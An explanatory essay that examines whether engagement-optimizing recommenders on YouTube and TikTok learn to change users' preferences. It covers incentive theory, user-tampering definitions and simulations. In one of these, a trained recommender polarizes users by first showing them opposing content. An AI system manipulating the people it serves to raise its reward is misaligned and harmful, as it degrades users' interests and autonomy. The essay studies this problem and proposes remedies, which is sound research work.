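# What audits of YouTube and TikTok recommendations imply for the claim that engagement algorithms manipulate user preferences

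## What is claimed when engagement algorithms are said to manipulate preferences?

Social media platforms and video sites use software to choose what each user sees. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that this software is typically designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item they are shown. He argued that changing users' preferences achieves this better than offering items they already like, because once users become more predictable, the software can supply items they are likely to click on. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably. The consequences he listed were a resurgence of fascism, the dissolution of the social contract that underlies the world's democracies, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.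 Freitas-Groff quotes and doubts this passage in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* The software would not have to be clever to have these effects, and Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us* quotes Russell's remark that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" and matter because they directly influence billions of people.

Russell's book presents the manipulation as already happening, but his later work states the claim more guardedly, giving reasons to expect it. In *Written Testimony* (2023), for a US Senate subcommittee, he based the claim on "theoretical analysis and simulations" and appealed to common sense for the step from predictable users to extreme ones. He also told the senators that company secrecy prevents the large-scale experiments that would test the claim. In support, he cited a study he had co-written. *Estimating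 and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that the degree of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

### Recommenders and engagement

A recommender is a system that chooses which items a user sees, usually by predicting the user's response to each. Recommenders produce both YouTube's homepage and TikTok's "For You" feed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the usual sequence. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast, crude search then picks candidates from what may be billions of items, a ranking step scores each candidate, and a last step reorders the list, for instance to avoid showing ten similar videos in a row.

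The score is where a system comes to favor one video over another. According to Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, it is typically a weighted combination of predicted responses and other signals. A simple version would be

$$\text{score} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + \text{other signals},$$

where $p_1$ might be the predicted probability that this user clicks, $p_2$ the probability that the user shares, and the weights $w$ reflect how much the platform values each response. The other signals can include the credibility of the source or the variety of a playlist.

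Engagement means the measured responses: clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. Platforms care about it as a means to other goals, such as long-run revenue. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) cites experiments in which people with engagement-ranked feeds kept returning at substantially higher rates than people with unranked ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives a more practical reason. A company has no good way to trace its long-run revenue back to the choice of one post for one user at one moment, but engagement provides feedback on every post.

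Platforms differ in which responses they count. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, YouTube ranks by expected watch time, so a video that the user ignores counts as zero and one that the user abandons after a minute counts as one minute. Before 2012 YouTube ranked by click-through, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. *Agentic AI* (2026) dates the change to around 2011–2012 and mentions session length as a second target. TikTok appears to combine likes, comments and play time, with a strong bonus for videos that people watch to the end. Russell's "click-through" was therefore out of date for YouTube when he published the book. His argument can still hold for watch time, since some tastes may yield more watch time than others, just as some yield more clicks. But his link between extreme views and predictable clicking would need new support, because a person can click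 very predictably and still watch little.

Users' responses to recommendations also train the recommender. If a viewer finishes two videos about woodworking, the platform ranks woodworking higher for that viewer, who then has more chances to watch it. This loop can prolong the effects of a passing event, and it can change a feed permanently even if the viewer's tastes stay the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized field experiment on a platform's temporary campaign to promote a social good. Users behaved differently during the campaign, the recommender learned from that behavior and reallocated space in their feeds between categories of content, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The study attributes the persistence to the recommender's adaptation and tries to separate this from simple persuasion.

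### Wanting, knowing and clicking

A preference, as the term is used here, is what a user would choose from a given set of options. It is easily confused with the user's information, beliefs and behavior, which a recommender can also change. Suppose YouTube recommends to the woodworking viewer a channel by a Japanese joiner he has never heard of. He gains information by learning that the channel exists. He may come to believe from its videos that hand tools are safer than power saws. His behavior also changes, because he clicks on every new upload. Yet he may still want exactly what he wanted before, and would have picked the channel a month earlier if someone had described it to him. His preference has changed only if he would now choose differently given the same options and the same information.

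Freitas-Groff makes this point with the example of discovering a new channel, and reads Russell as claiming that algorithms change what people want even when their information is held constant. This is a much stronger claim than saying that recommendations lead people to watch new things.

Engagement data alone cannot separate these cases, since all of them end in a click. A click also doesn't show that the user valued the item. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, note that people reply to posts because they are angry, click to find out more, and watch addictive videos out of temptation. *Recommended Selves* (2026) gives the example of a person who hate-watches a video and hopes never to see another like it. That person's record may look identical to a fan's. The errors may also lean in one direction. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions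 on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioral signals over-represent quick emotional reactions and under-represent reflective choice.

The research literature uses the word "preferences" loosely. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the term "unconscionably vague" and observe that it often covers moods and beliefs as well as likes. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. Readers can therefore mistake a result about one of these for a result about another.

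What people like affects what they watch, and what they watch can also affect what they like. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) warns that a recommender that nudges viewing could set off a runaway loop between the two. So when logs show a user watching more and more of something, there are several possible explanations. Ashton and Franklin point out that the system may have learned what the user liked all along, the user may have changed, or the system may have taught the user to behave in ways that raise its score.

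### Three claims that can come apart

The charge that recommenders manipulate preferences contains three claims, and the evidence for each comes from different sources. The exposure claim is that a recommender changes what a user sees over time. The influence claim is that what a user sees changes what the user wants. The learning claim is that a recommender learns to choose items *because* they change the user in ways that increase its later reward.

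Notation from Carroll and colleagues' 2022 study helps distinguish the exposure, influence and learning claims. They represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and an item as a matching list $x_t$, and model the value the user gets from engaging with the item as the product $u_t^{\top} x_t$. For a user who cares a good deal about woodworking and a little about politics, the product is high for a woodworking video and low for a political one. The exposure claim concerns the items on offer, from which the user picks $x_t$. The influence claim concerns whether $u_t$ changes in response to those items. The learning claim concerns the rule the recommender uses to choose what to offer, and whether training shaped that rule through the rule's effects on later values of $u$.

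The exposure claim can be true even if the influence claim is false. For example, a new account's feed might start with popular videos and become mostly woodworking within a week because the viewer already liked woodworking. The recommender would have adjusted the feed to match the viewer's preferences without changing them.

A recommender could also influence preferences without the kind of learning that Russell describes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a recommender that optimizes for immediate enjoyment and so offers more and more short, fast, stimulating videos, which may over time reduce its users' patience for longer ones. Its training does not reward this loss of patience, which is a by-product of offering videos that people enjoy now. Carroll and colleagues go further and argue that any recommender will have some influence on preferences, even a myopic one, whose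 training counts only the immediate response to each recommendation. If they are right, evidence that recommendations change people does not show whether any recommender has learned to exploit that influence, because every recommender has some.

To establish the learning claim one would have to compare the recommender with a version of itself that does not exist. Kasirzadeh and Evans spell out the comparison. Take the rule that the recommender actually learned, and ask what rule the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two rules would make a different recommendation in even one situation, the recommender exploits what they call user tampering. They separate this from the weaker condition that tampering is learnable, which holds when the system is able to affect the user's preferences and would earn more reward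 by doing so. A system may be in that position and never learn to take advantage of it. (The broader technical name for a change in a learning system's inputs that its own outputs cause is auto-induced distributional shift.)

The word "preference" does make their comparison vague. A recommender that planned ahead might give up a click today to show the woodworking viewer the joiner's channel, because viewers who discover it go on to watch forty more videos. It would be selecting the channel for its later effect on the viewer, but that effect is a change in what the viewer knows. Evidence that a recommender plans ahead therefore does not by itself show that it has learned to change what people want.

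### What "manipulate" adds to "influence"

Almost everything people read or watch influences them, but only some of that influence is called manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four elements in existing definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

An incentive exists when a behavior would raise the system's reward in training. Intent here means that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves some objective, so that its influence is systematic rather than accidental. This does not imply that the system is conscious or that its designers wanted the influence. An engineer may choose watch time as the reward solely to get rid of clickbait. If some sequence of videos makes people watch more next month, and next month's watch time counts in training, then training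 can favor that sequence even if no one at the company ever thought of it. The learning claim does not require human intention, which is why Russell could tell the Senate that polarization might follow even though the algorithms are "entirely neutral".

Whether manipulation must be covert is more contested. For Carroll and colleagues in their 2023 paper, it probably must be, because influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. Ashton and Franklin think a person can be manipulated while fully knowing how it works. The dispute matters little in practice for recommenders, since few users know how their feeds are made.

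Harm is the hardest part of the claim to settle by measurement, because some changes in taste are welcome. Ashton and Franklin report that one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he did not. A recommender that changed his taste would be doing him a favor. They conclude that one cannot tell manipulation from help without knowing people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. But a definition that leaves out harm would count a tutoring program as manipulative for learning which order of math exercises best improves its students' understanding. Carroll and colleagues use this example to argue against the view that all intentional influence is manipulative.

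The learning claim concerns two of the four, incentive and intent, which are questions of fact about how a system came to behave as it does. If the claim is false, Russell's picture of an algorithm that learns to modify its users to increase its reward is wrong, though recommenders may still harm people the way a diet of junk food does. If the claim is true, whether users mind is still an open question.

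### How outsiders have looked

Independent researchers can rarely see how a platform trains its recommender. Carroll and colleagues observe that nearly all popular systems are proprietary, and that companies have little reason to open them to studies that might embarrass them. So most outside work consists of audits, which examine the system's output.

A sock-puppet audit uses automated accounts that follow a viewing script. Researchers might have one account watch conservative news and another watch cooking videos, let both follow the recommendations, and record what the platform offers each. This gives them full control over each account's history.

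A browsing-log audit examines what real users watched and how they reached it, whether through a recommendation, a search, a subscription or a link on another site. The records come from paid panels, browser extensions that volunteers install, or histories that users donate. Researchers can observe real habits this way, but they can't control them.

Both kinds of audit can look for recommendation drift, a gradual change in the topic, slant or extremity of what one account receives. They have found mixed results on YouTube and TikTok, often with only weak drift. These results bear most directly on the exposure claim, while Russell's argument depends on the learning claim. Weak drift might mean that recommenders have not learned to change users' preferences. It could also occur if they optimize over too short a period for a change in taste to increase engagement, or if the change takes a form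 that audits do not measure.

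## When does maximizing engagement reward changing the user?

Training favors changing a user's tastes only if the change brings in more engagement than it costs, and only if training can register the gain. That takes four conditions:

1. Recommendations can move preferences.
2. Some preferences yield more engagement than others.
3. Training counts rewards far enough into the future to include the gain.
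4. The effect is large enough for the recommender to learn it from noisy data.

Maximizing engagement rewards changing the user if recommendations can shift preferences, as the influence claim holds, and if some preferences lead to more engagement than others. Carroll and colleagues gave two reasons in their 2022 study why engagement might differ. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and people with a strong preference for one kind of content may engage more than people with neutral preferences.

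Changing a user can lower engagement at first, so the system needs a long enough horizon to make up the loss. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Bob, who at first hates conspiracy theories. He rates the first one he sees at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. The total reward is zero after two showings and positive from the third, so with a horizon of three steps or more the best policy is to convert him. Bob's original objection counts only once because each rating reflects what he wants when he gives it, as clicks and watch time do.

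### A worked example

Bob's conversion is certain and immediate, but a more realistic recommender would face small and uncertain effects. Suppose at each step it can show a user one of two items. The item that best matches the user's present taste gets a click with probability 0.30. The other gets a click with probability 0.20, but each time the user sees it, their taste changes permanently with probability $q$. From then on, the recommender can get a click with probability 0.50 at every step. Let $g$ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward for each further step into the future.

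Showing the taste-changing item costs 0.10 expected clicks now. With probability $q$, it raises the click probability by 0.20 at every later step. Those later steps have weights $g$, $g^2$, $g^3$ and so on, which add up to $g/(1-g)$. Changing the user therefore pays when

$$g \times q \times 0.20 > 0.10 \times (1 - g).$$

If $q$ is 0.05, $g$ must exceed 0.909, and if $q$ is 0.005, $g$ must exceed 0.990. The sum of all the weights, including the present step's, is $1/(1-g)$, which roughly measures how many steps training takes into account. It is about 11 at the first threshold and about 101 at the second. At $q = 0.05$, each showing adds an expected 0.01 clicks per later step, so ten later steps make up for the initial loss of 0.10. At $q = 0.005$, the gain per step is one tenth as large, so making up the loss takes a hundred later steps.

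A step here is one recommendation, and a hundred recommendations can take very different amounts of time. Someone who scrolls through fifty short videos a day gets there in two days, while someone who watches one film every evening needs more than three months. (A fifteen-second video may also do less to anyone's taste than a film.)

The example assumes that the new taste is permanent. Carroll and colleagues make a similar assumption in the main theorem of their 2024 paper. The theorem covers a person with two possible sets of preferences, where a particular action reliably moves them from one to the other and nothing moves them back. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a sufficiently long horizon always makes the change worthwhile, because the gain keeps accumulating until it exceeds the one-time loss of reward from making the change.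 This no longer follows if the new taste wears off. In the example with $q = 0.05$, a taste that lasts fewer than ten steps on average never makes up for the reward lost in creating it, however long the horizon.

Longer horizons can also remove a reason to influence users. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A myopic recommender keeps showing it, while one with a longer horizon may learn that it reduces total engagement. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon can therefore raise the reward for some kinds of influence and lower it for others.

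Even when changing the user would increase engagement, the recommender has to learn this from data. If one group of users saw the taste-changing item once and another saw the matching item, their click probabilities at the next step would differ by 0.01 at $q = 0.05$. Because clicks are noisy, it would take about 17,000 users in each group for that gap to reach twice its standard error, and about 1.7 million in each group at $q = 0.005$. Recording many later clicks from each user would reduce these numbers, but ordinary logs rarely contain such a clean comparison.

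People's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the platform, such as a new job or an election. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model populations that change both in response to a deployed system and on their own, and work out when repeated retraining keeps up with those changes. A recommender can track changing tastes without identifying the cause, but to gain engagement by changing them, it has to detect the effect of its own recommendations.

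### Changing users with no incentive to do so

Now suppose the taste-changing item gets a click with probability 0.30, the same as the matching item. Any recommender that gives some weight to the future should choose it. For a myopic recommender, the two items are equally good. If it chooses between them at random, it will show the taste-changing item half the time, and at $q = 0.05$ about 92% of users will have changed after a hundred recommendations, even though nothing in its training rewarded the change. If the taste-changing item's click probability were 0.31, the myopic recommender would show it every time and change users faster.

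From outside, a myopic recommender would look much like one that had learned to change its users. In both cases, tastes move toward whatever gets more clicks, and engagement rises. The difference is visible only when changing users' tastes means losing clicks at first, because a myopic recommender won't give up clicks today for clicks later. Evidence that a recommender gives up immediate engagement and regains it only through changes in its users would therefore be a much stronger sign of learning than evidence that users changed.

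### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

A recommender that changes its users causes auto-induced distributional shift, a term introduced in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Such shifts aren't always bad. An effective collision alarm, for example, changes its own data because drivers who hear it avoid crashing.

A recommender can cause the shift by changing which users stay or by changing what each user wants. Inflammatory articles, for example, can attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. Only a change in what users want bears on the influence claim, but the two are easy to confuse in aggregate data. Suppose half of users click with probability 0.50 and the other half with probability 0.10, so the average is 0.30. If everyone in the low-clicking half leaves, the average rises to 0.50 even though nobody's taste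 has changed.

Whether a platform benefits from losing those users depends on what it maximizes. Losing them raises clicks per recommendation but lowers total clicks per round from 30 to 25. Krueger and colleagues score their recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks, so it scores better when users who are hard to predict leave. A platform that maximizes total watch time has a reason to keep them.

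Krueger and colleagues then separate three things that people often confuse when they say a system "has an incentive". An incentive is *present* if the behavior would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would come to show the behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and training; otherwise it is hidden. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. A learner can fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little data, the problem is too hard or another way of improving performance is easier.

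In the worked example, the recommender has an incentive to change the user if its performance measure counts enough later clicks. Myopic training, which uses only immediate clicks, should hide this incentive. Training over a long horizon reveals it, and whether the recommender then pursues it depends largely on the noise in the data. Much of the argument about recommenders depends on whether myopic training reliably keeps the incentive hidden.

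### Two tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built two small "unit tests" to check this. In each, a learner can do better by changing its future inputs, but the designer wants it to ignore that option. The tests are simple enough that a learner exposed to this incentive should pursue it.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both are zero on average, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no variance at the next step and can be predicted perfectly. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now but removes the other number's variance from the error at the next step. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes worse guesses now to reduce its later error.

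The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but loses a full point at the next step. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating would earn more total discounted reward at any discount factor above 0.5, but the researchers set it to 0, so a myopic learner should defect. Cooperating, which fails the test, corresponds to a recommender giving up a click now to have a more profitable user later.

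Krueger and colleagues deliberately made cooperation reduce immediate reward. In an appendix, they also consider versions where cooperation leaves immediate reward unchanged or increases it. A myopic learner may cooperate in those versions, just as the myopic recommender changed users when doing so didn't reduce its immediate reward.

Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed both tests. Many failed once the researchers added population-based training, an outer loop that compares many learners running in parallel and selects which to keep. After each interval, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate.

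The outer loop can reveal the incentive because it selects on results that the individual learners' updates don't take into account. Each learner updates only on its immediate reward, but its reward at the end of an interval depends partly on what it did earlier. If a learner happens to cooperate, its next score is a point higher, so the outer loop is more likely to copy it, even though no one changed the reward or told any learner to plan ahead. Failure was more common with larger populations, which contain more learners that cooperate by chance, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy them.

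Companies also choose between recommenders by comparing their results. For example, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes A/B tests at Pinterest in which new reward signals improved engagement and retention. Such tests compare far fewer versions than population-based training does, so any selection for recommenders that change users would be much weaker.

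Population-based training sometimes produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, so a longer view is not the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suspected that a correlation also contributed. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperating tends to coincide with good rewards. To test the longer view separately, they used a different outer loop, which adds up reward over the interval, and cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. To test the correlation, they used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. It still learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. They had to choose the starting conditions to get this result, and without them Q-learning always defected, but the result shows that setting the discount factor to 0 does not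 guarantee myopic behavior.

The proposed remedy is context swapping, in which several learners train in separate copies of the environment and move to a different copy at every step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. Cooperating therefore gives it no advantage over its rivals, so the outer loop doesn't favor copying it. In a recommender, one version would change a user's taste and another would get the extra clicks. In both unit tests, swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although with only ten learners and an interval of one step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. Swapping did not work well in the simulated news recommender, because the copies of the user population grew apart and needed different recommendations.

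### The incentive in a causal diagram

The unit tests show whether a given learner responds to an incentive. To check whether the incentive could exist at all, one can draw the problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable, which means roughly that influencing the variable is a way to get reward. It proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the system's decision, through the variable, to the reward. One of its examples is a recommender whose posts affect a user's opinions, which then affect clicks.

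Kasirzadeh and Evans apply this method to recommenders that plan ahead. Their diagram includes what the recommender can observe, which is mainly its recent recommendations and the user's responses. They argue that these observations are not enough, and give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to read an article on federal politics next.

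So Kasirzadeh and Evans add the user's hidden preferences to the diagram, written $\theta$. This creates the chain

$$A_x \to \theta_{x+1} \to S_{x+2} \to R_{x+1}.$$

The recommendation at step $x$ changes the user's preferences at the next step. Those preferences affect the user's response to the next recommendation. The recommender records this response in its state $S$, and the response determines the reward for that next recommendation. The changed preferences do not affect $R_x$, the reward for the original recommendation, so if training counts only $R_x$, the diagram contains no incentive to change preferences.

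The diagram makes their two definitions of user tampering precise. Tampering is *learnable* if the recommender can raise its expected reward by affecting $\theta$ at some step, and *exploited* if, in at least one state $s$,

$$\pi(s) \neq \pi'(s),$$

where $\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi'$ is its counterpart from the imagined world in which recommendations leave preferences alone.

In the worked example with $q = 0.05$, tampering is learnable at a discount factor of 0.95 but not at 0.5, where the lost click outweighs the later gain. The diagram is the same in both cases, so its arrows alone cannot show whether tampering is learnable. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

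Everitt and colleagues also leave out side effects, so their sense of "incentive" is narrower than the one in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper. Under the 2024 definition, a system has an incentive to influence a person whenever every optimal policy changes the person's preferences compared with a policy of doing nothing. If doing nothing means showing the matching item, the myopic recommender whose taste-changing item earns 0.31 has an incentive to change the user under this definition, since its best policy always does so. It has none under Everitt and colleagues' definition, because the changed taste does not help it get the click. This difference largely explains why researchers can disagree about whether short horizons remove the incentive to influence users. The narrower sense is the relevant one for the learning claim, which is about items chosen *because* of the change they cause.

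*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that a recommender has an incentive to change a user's opinions only if content affects those opinions and the opinions affect its reward. Everitt and colleagues propose removing the second effect. The designer would train a separate model of the user's original preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of actual clicks. Changing the user would then not increase the recommender's reward.

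Most recommenders already rank by predicted engagement, but this does not guarantee that they are safe, because a model trained on ordinary logs learns from people whom earlier recommendations have already affected. If users tend to click more on political videos after watching one, the model's predictions can include that effect, and the recommender can again gain by causing it. *Discovering Agents* (2022) raises this problem, which Everitt and colleagues had anticipated. They suggested training the model on posts offered one at a time. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that a model fixed on the user's original tastes would also serve people badly when their interests change for their own reasons.

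The definition of exploited tampering also has a problem, because read literally it can apply to a recommender that only predicts the next click. Suppose the same myopic recommender is trained in two worlds, and seeing woodworking videos makes people like woodworking only in the first. A user in each world has seen ten woodworking videos and clicked on two. In the first world, the ten videos will have raised the user's interest, so the recommender may correctly predict a click and offer an eleventh. In the second, it may offer a cooking video. Because the two policies differ, the recommender counts as exploiting tampering.

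Requiring that tampering also be learnable would exclude this recommender, because its training does not count the later reward. For a recommender that does plan ahead, a difference between the two policies could still come partly from better prediction. To test for this, a researcher would need to check whether the recommender gives up immediate clicks to change users' preferences, and train it both with and without its effect on those preferences. A researcher can do this in a simulation, because its designer decides how users respond.

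## What have simulated recommenders learned to do?

Between 2020 and 2023, three groups of researchers trained recommenders on simulated users whose preferences could change. In all three simulations, the recommenders learned to change users' preferences in ways that raised the recommenders' scores. But the results depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions about how preferences change and which preferences bring more engagement.

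### A news site that selects for accuracy

Krueger and colleagues followed their unit tests with a toy news site with several types of user and article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. Users of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like the top article. Their interest in its topic also goes up, even if they clicked on something else. Krueger and colleagues based this last rule on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a claim more believable after seeing it before.

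The recommender is a small neural network that learns only to predict the next click. The researchers ran 20 trials with ordinary training and 20 with population-based training, using the same random seeds for both. Population-based training, which had caused failures in the unit tests, adds an outer loop that compared 20 learners every 10 steps and kept copies of the most accurate.

With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they began. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

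Some of this extra change could come from better prediction, since a recommender that predicts people's tastes more accurately can show them more of what they like. So Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at the same accuracy. The outer loop changed users less than ordinary training did when accuracy was below about 60%, and more when it was above that. They concluded that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive. This fits the requirement that a recommender be able to detect the effects of its own recommendations. However, learners in the outer loop became accurate sooner, and changes in users build up over time, so some of this pattern may reflect timing.

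Krueger and colleagues stress that users change in this environment "by construction", so the experiment tests only whether the outer loop makes them change faster or further. The pattern also held only when the audience's makeup changed faster than individual interests did, so it is most relevant to a site that gains by losing some of its readers.

### Opposing content first

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that plans ahead. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing every time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. The five users start with these probabilities of clicking:

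| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this rule from research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. The recommender's only information is how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many of them the user clicked, so it is not given the rule or told which user it is serving.

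The simulated recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For a left-wing user, it spends roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which help it infer the user's preferences. In the second quarter it mostly recommends right-wing articles, even though the user rarely clicks on them. In the second half it mostly recommends left-wing articles to the user, who is now more partisan. It follows the same strategy for right-wing users, with the sides swapped. The same phases appeared with users who were not in its training, including one who clicked on left-wing articles half the time.

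Showing a strong-left user some right-wing articles first can bring more clicks overall. If the user's preferences never changed, 30 left-wing articles would bring an average of 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise the user's probability of clicking on left-wing ones to 0.75, those eight would bring an average of 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 recommendations 16.5, for a total of 17.3. A myopic recommender that knew these probabilities would never show the right-wing articles, because each is less likely to be clicked than a left-wing one.

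The recommender shows most of the early right-wing articles after it has already tested the user's response to other sources, so it is probably not showing them just to find out what the user likes. By comparison, the polarization rule gives the recommender nothing to gain from changing the centrist user, and it mostly recommends centrist articles to that user throughout.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned strategy with a crude alternative, which recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks to the source with the most clicks per recommendation. The crude rule earned about as much. They find this alarming, because training settled on the polarizing strategy every time they repeated it, although a much less harmful one was nearly as good. It also means that deliberate polarization gained little over the crude rule. (About three of the ten random articles would come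 from the opposing side, so the crude rule polarizes users a little by accident.)

A recommender learning from noisy data could easily miss such a small gain. Kasirzadeh and Evans avoided this problem by using a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best strategy. Commercial systems would need deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network and might settle on a safe strategy even when a polarizing one yields more reward. The simulation therefore shows that polarizing users is the best strategy under these rules, but not whether a commercial system would find it.

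Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, built on this work by giving agents rewards designed to encourage manipulation. This is a different concern from a recommender learning to manipulate users without its designer intending it. Sparr does not claim that platforms now use such rewards.

### Engagement judged by the user's original preferences

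Carroll and colleagues (2022) represent a simulated user's preferences as a direction, like a compass bearing. All users start near 130°. They designed the simulation so that users choose more predictably around 80° and, especially, around 270°. A predictable user picks well-matched items more often, so engagement is higher there. The simulation therefore assumes the first step of Russell's argument, that predictable users are more profitable.

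At each step, the simulated users move toward preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, while giving some weight to what they want now. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Under this rule, the recommender can influence users because the items it shows now affect what they expect to see later.

In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained over a long horizon earned 7.49 in total engagement per user, against 5.71 for a myopic one. They then scored the items users chose by the preferences those users had at the start. The long-horizon recommender scored −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99, so users of the long-horizon recommender chose items that were worth almost nothing to them by their initial preferences.

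Original preferences are a crude standard, because people's preferences also change without steering. For a third score, Carroll and colleagues therefore worked out how each user's preferences would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random, and judged the items it actually chose by those preferences.

They also trained penalized recommenders, which maximize the sum of all three scores and so lose reward when they move users far from either standard.

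| Preferences used to judge the chosen items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalized myopic | Penalized long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of choosing | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The penalty worked best for the long-horizon recommender, which can plan to avoid changes that would later reduce its reward. But that recommender's engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. This was lower than the engagement of the ordinary myopic recommender. A platform that cared only about engagement would have no reason to adopt the penalty.

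A random recommender isn't a neutral standard either. In this simulation, users who received random items drifted toward the region opposite the one the trained recommenders favored, so some of the gap on the third score comes from the random recommender's own effect on users. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less far.

Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that real settings may lack this property. Like the two earlier simulations, theirs shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a recommender under the right conditions. None of the three simulations can show how often real platforms meet those conditions, or how much engagement a platform would gain by changing its users' preferences.

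### Estimating changes before deployment

Carroll and colleagues also wanted to help companies predict, before releasing a new recommender, how it would change their users. Their method starts with records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from part of their history. An assumed formula turns that estimate into a prediction of the user's next choice, and training adjusts the network until these predictions closely match the recorded choices.

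The company can then simulate the new recommender. The recommender offers a list of items, the model draws a likely choice, and that choice is added to the history for the next step. Repeating this for many simulated users gives a forecast of how preferences would develop.

The researchers tested the method on 10,000 simulated ten-step histories, using 7,500 for training and the rest for validation. Its estimates of users' next preferences were almost as good as those from an exact calculation using the true rules of preference change. Its scores for the long-horizon recommender were much less accurate. It estimated a score of 1.28 by users' original preferences, when the true score was −0.08, and 2.05 by the random-recommender standard, when the true score was −1.09. These errors made a harmful recommender look fairly harmless. The method still ranked the penalized recommender higher, with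 a combined score of 14.87 against 8.91, so it could help a company choose between the two but not decide whether either is safe.

The method would be harder to check with real people, since nobody can look up their true preferences. It also needs a reasonable formula for how people choose, and records from varied recommenders. If past recommenders all behaved alike, the model would have little basis for predicting how people respond to a new one.

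### Loops that need no incentive

The myopic recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation moved users without any reward for doing so. Several mathematical models explain how this can happen.

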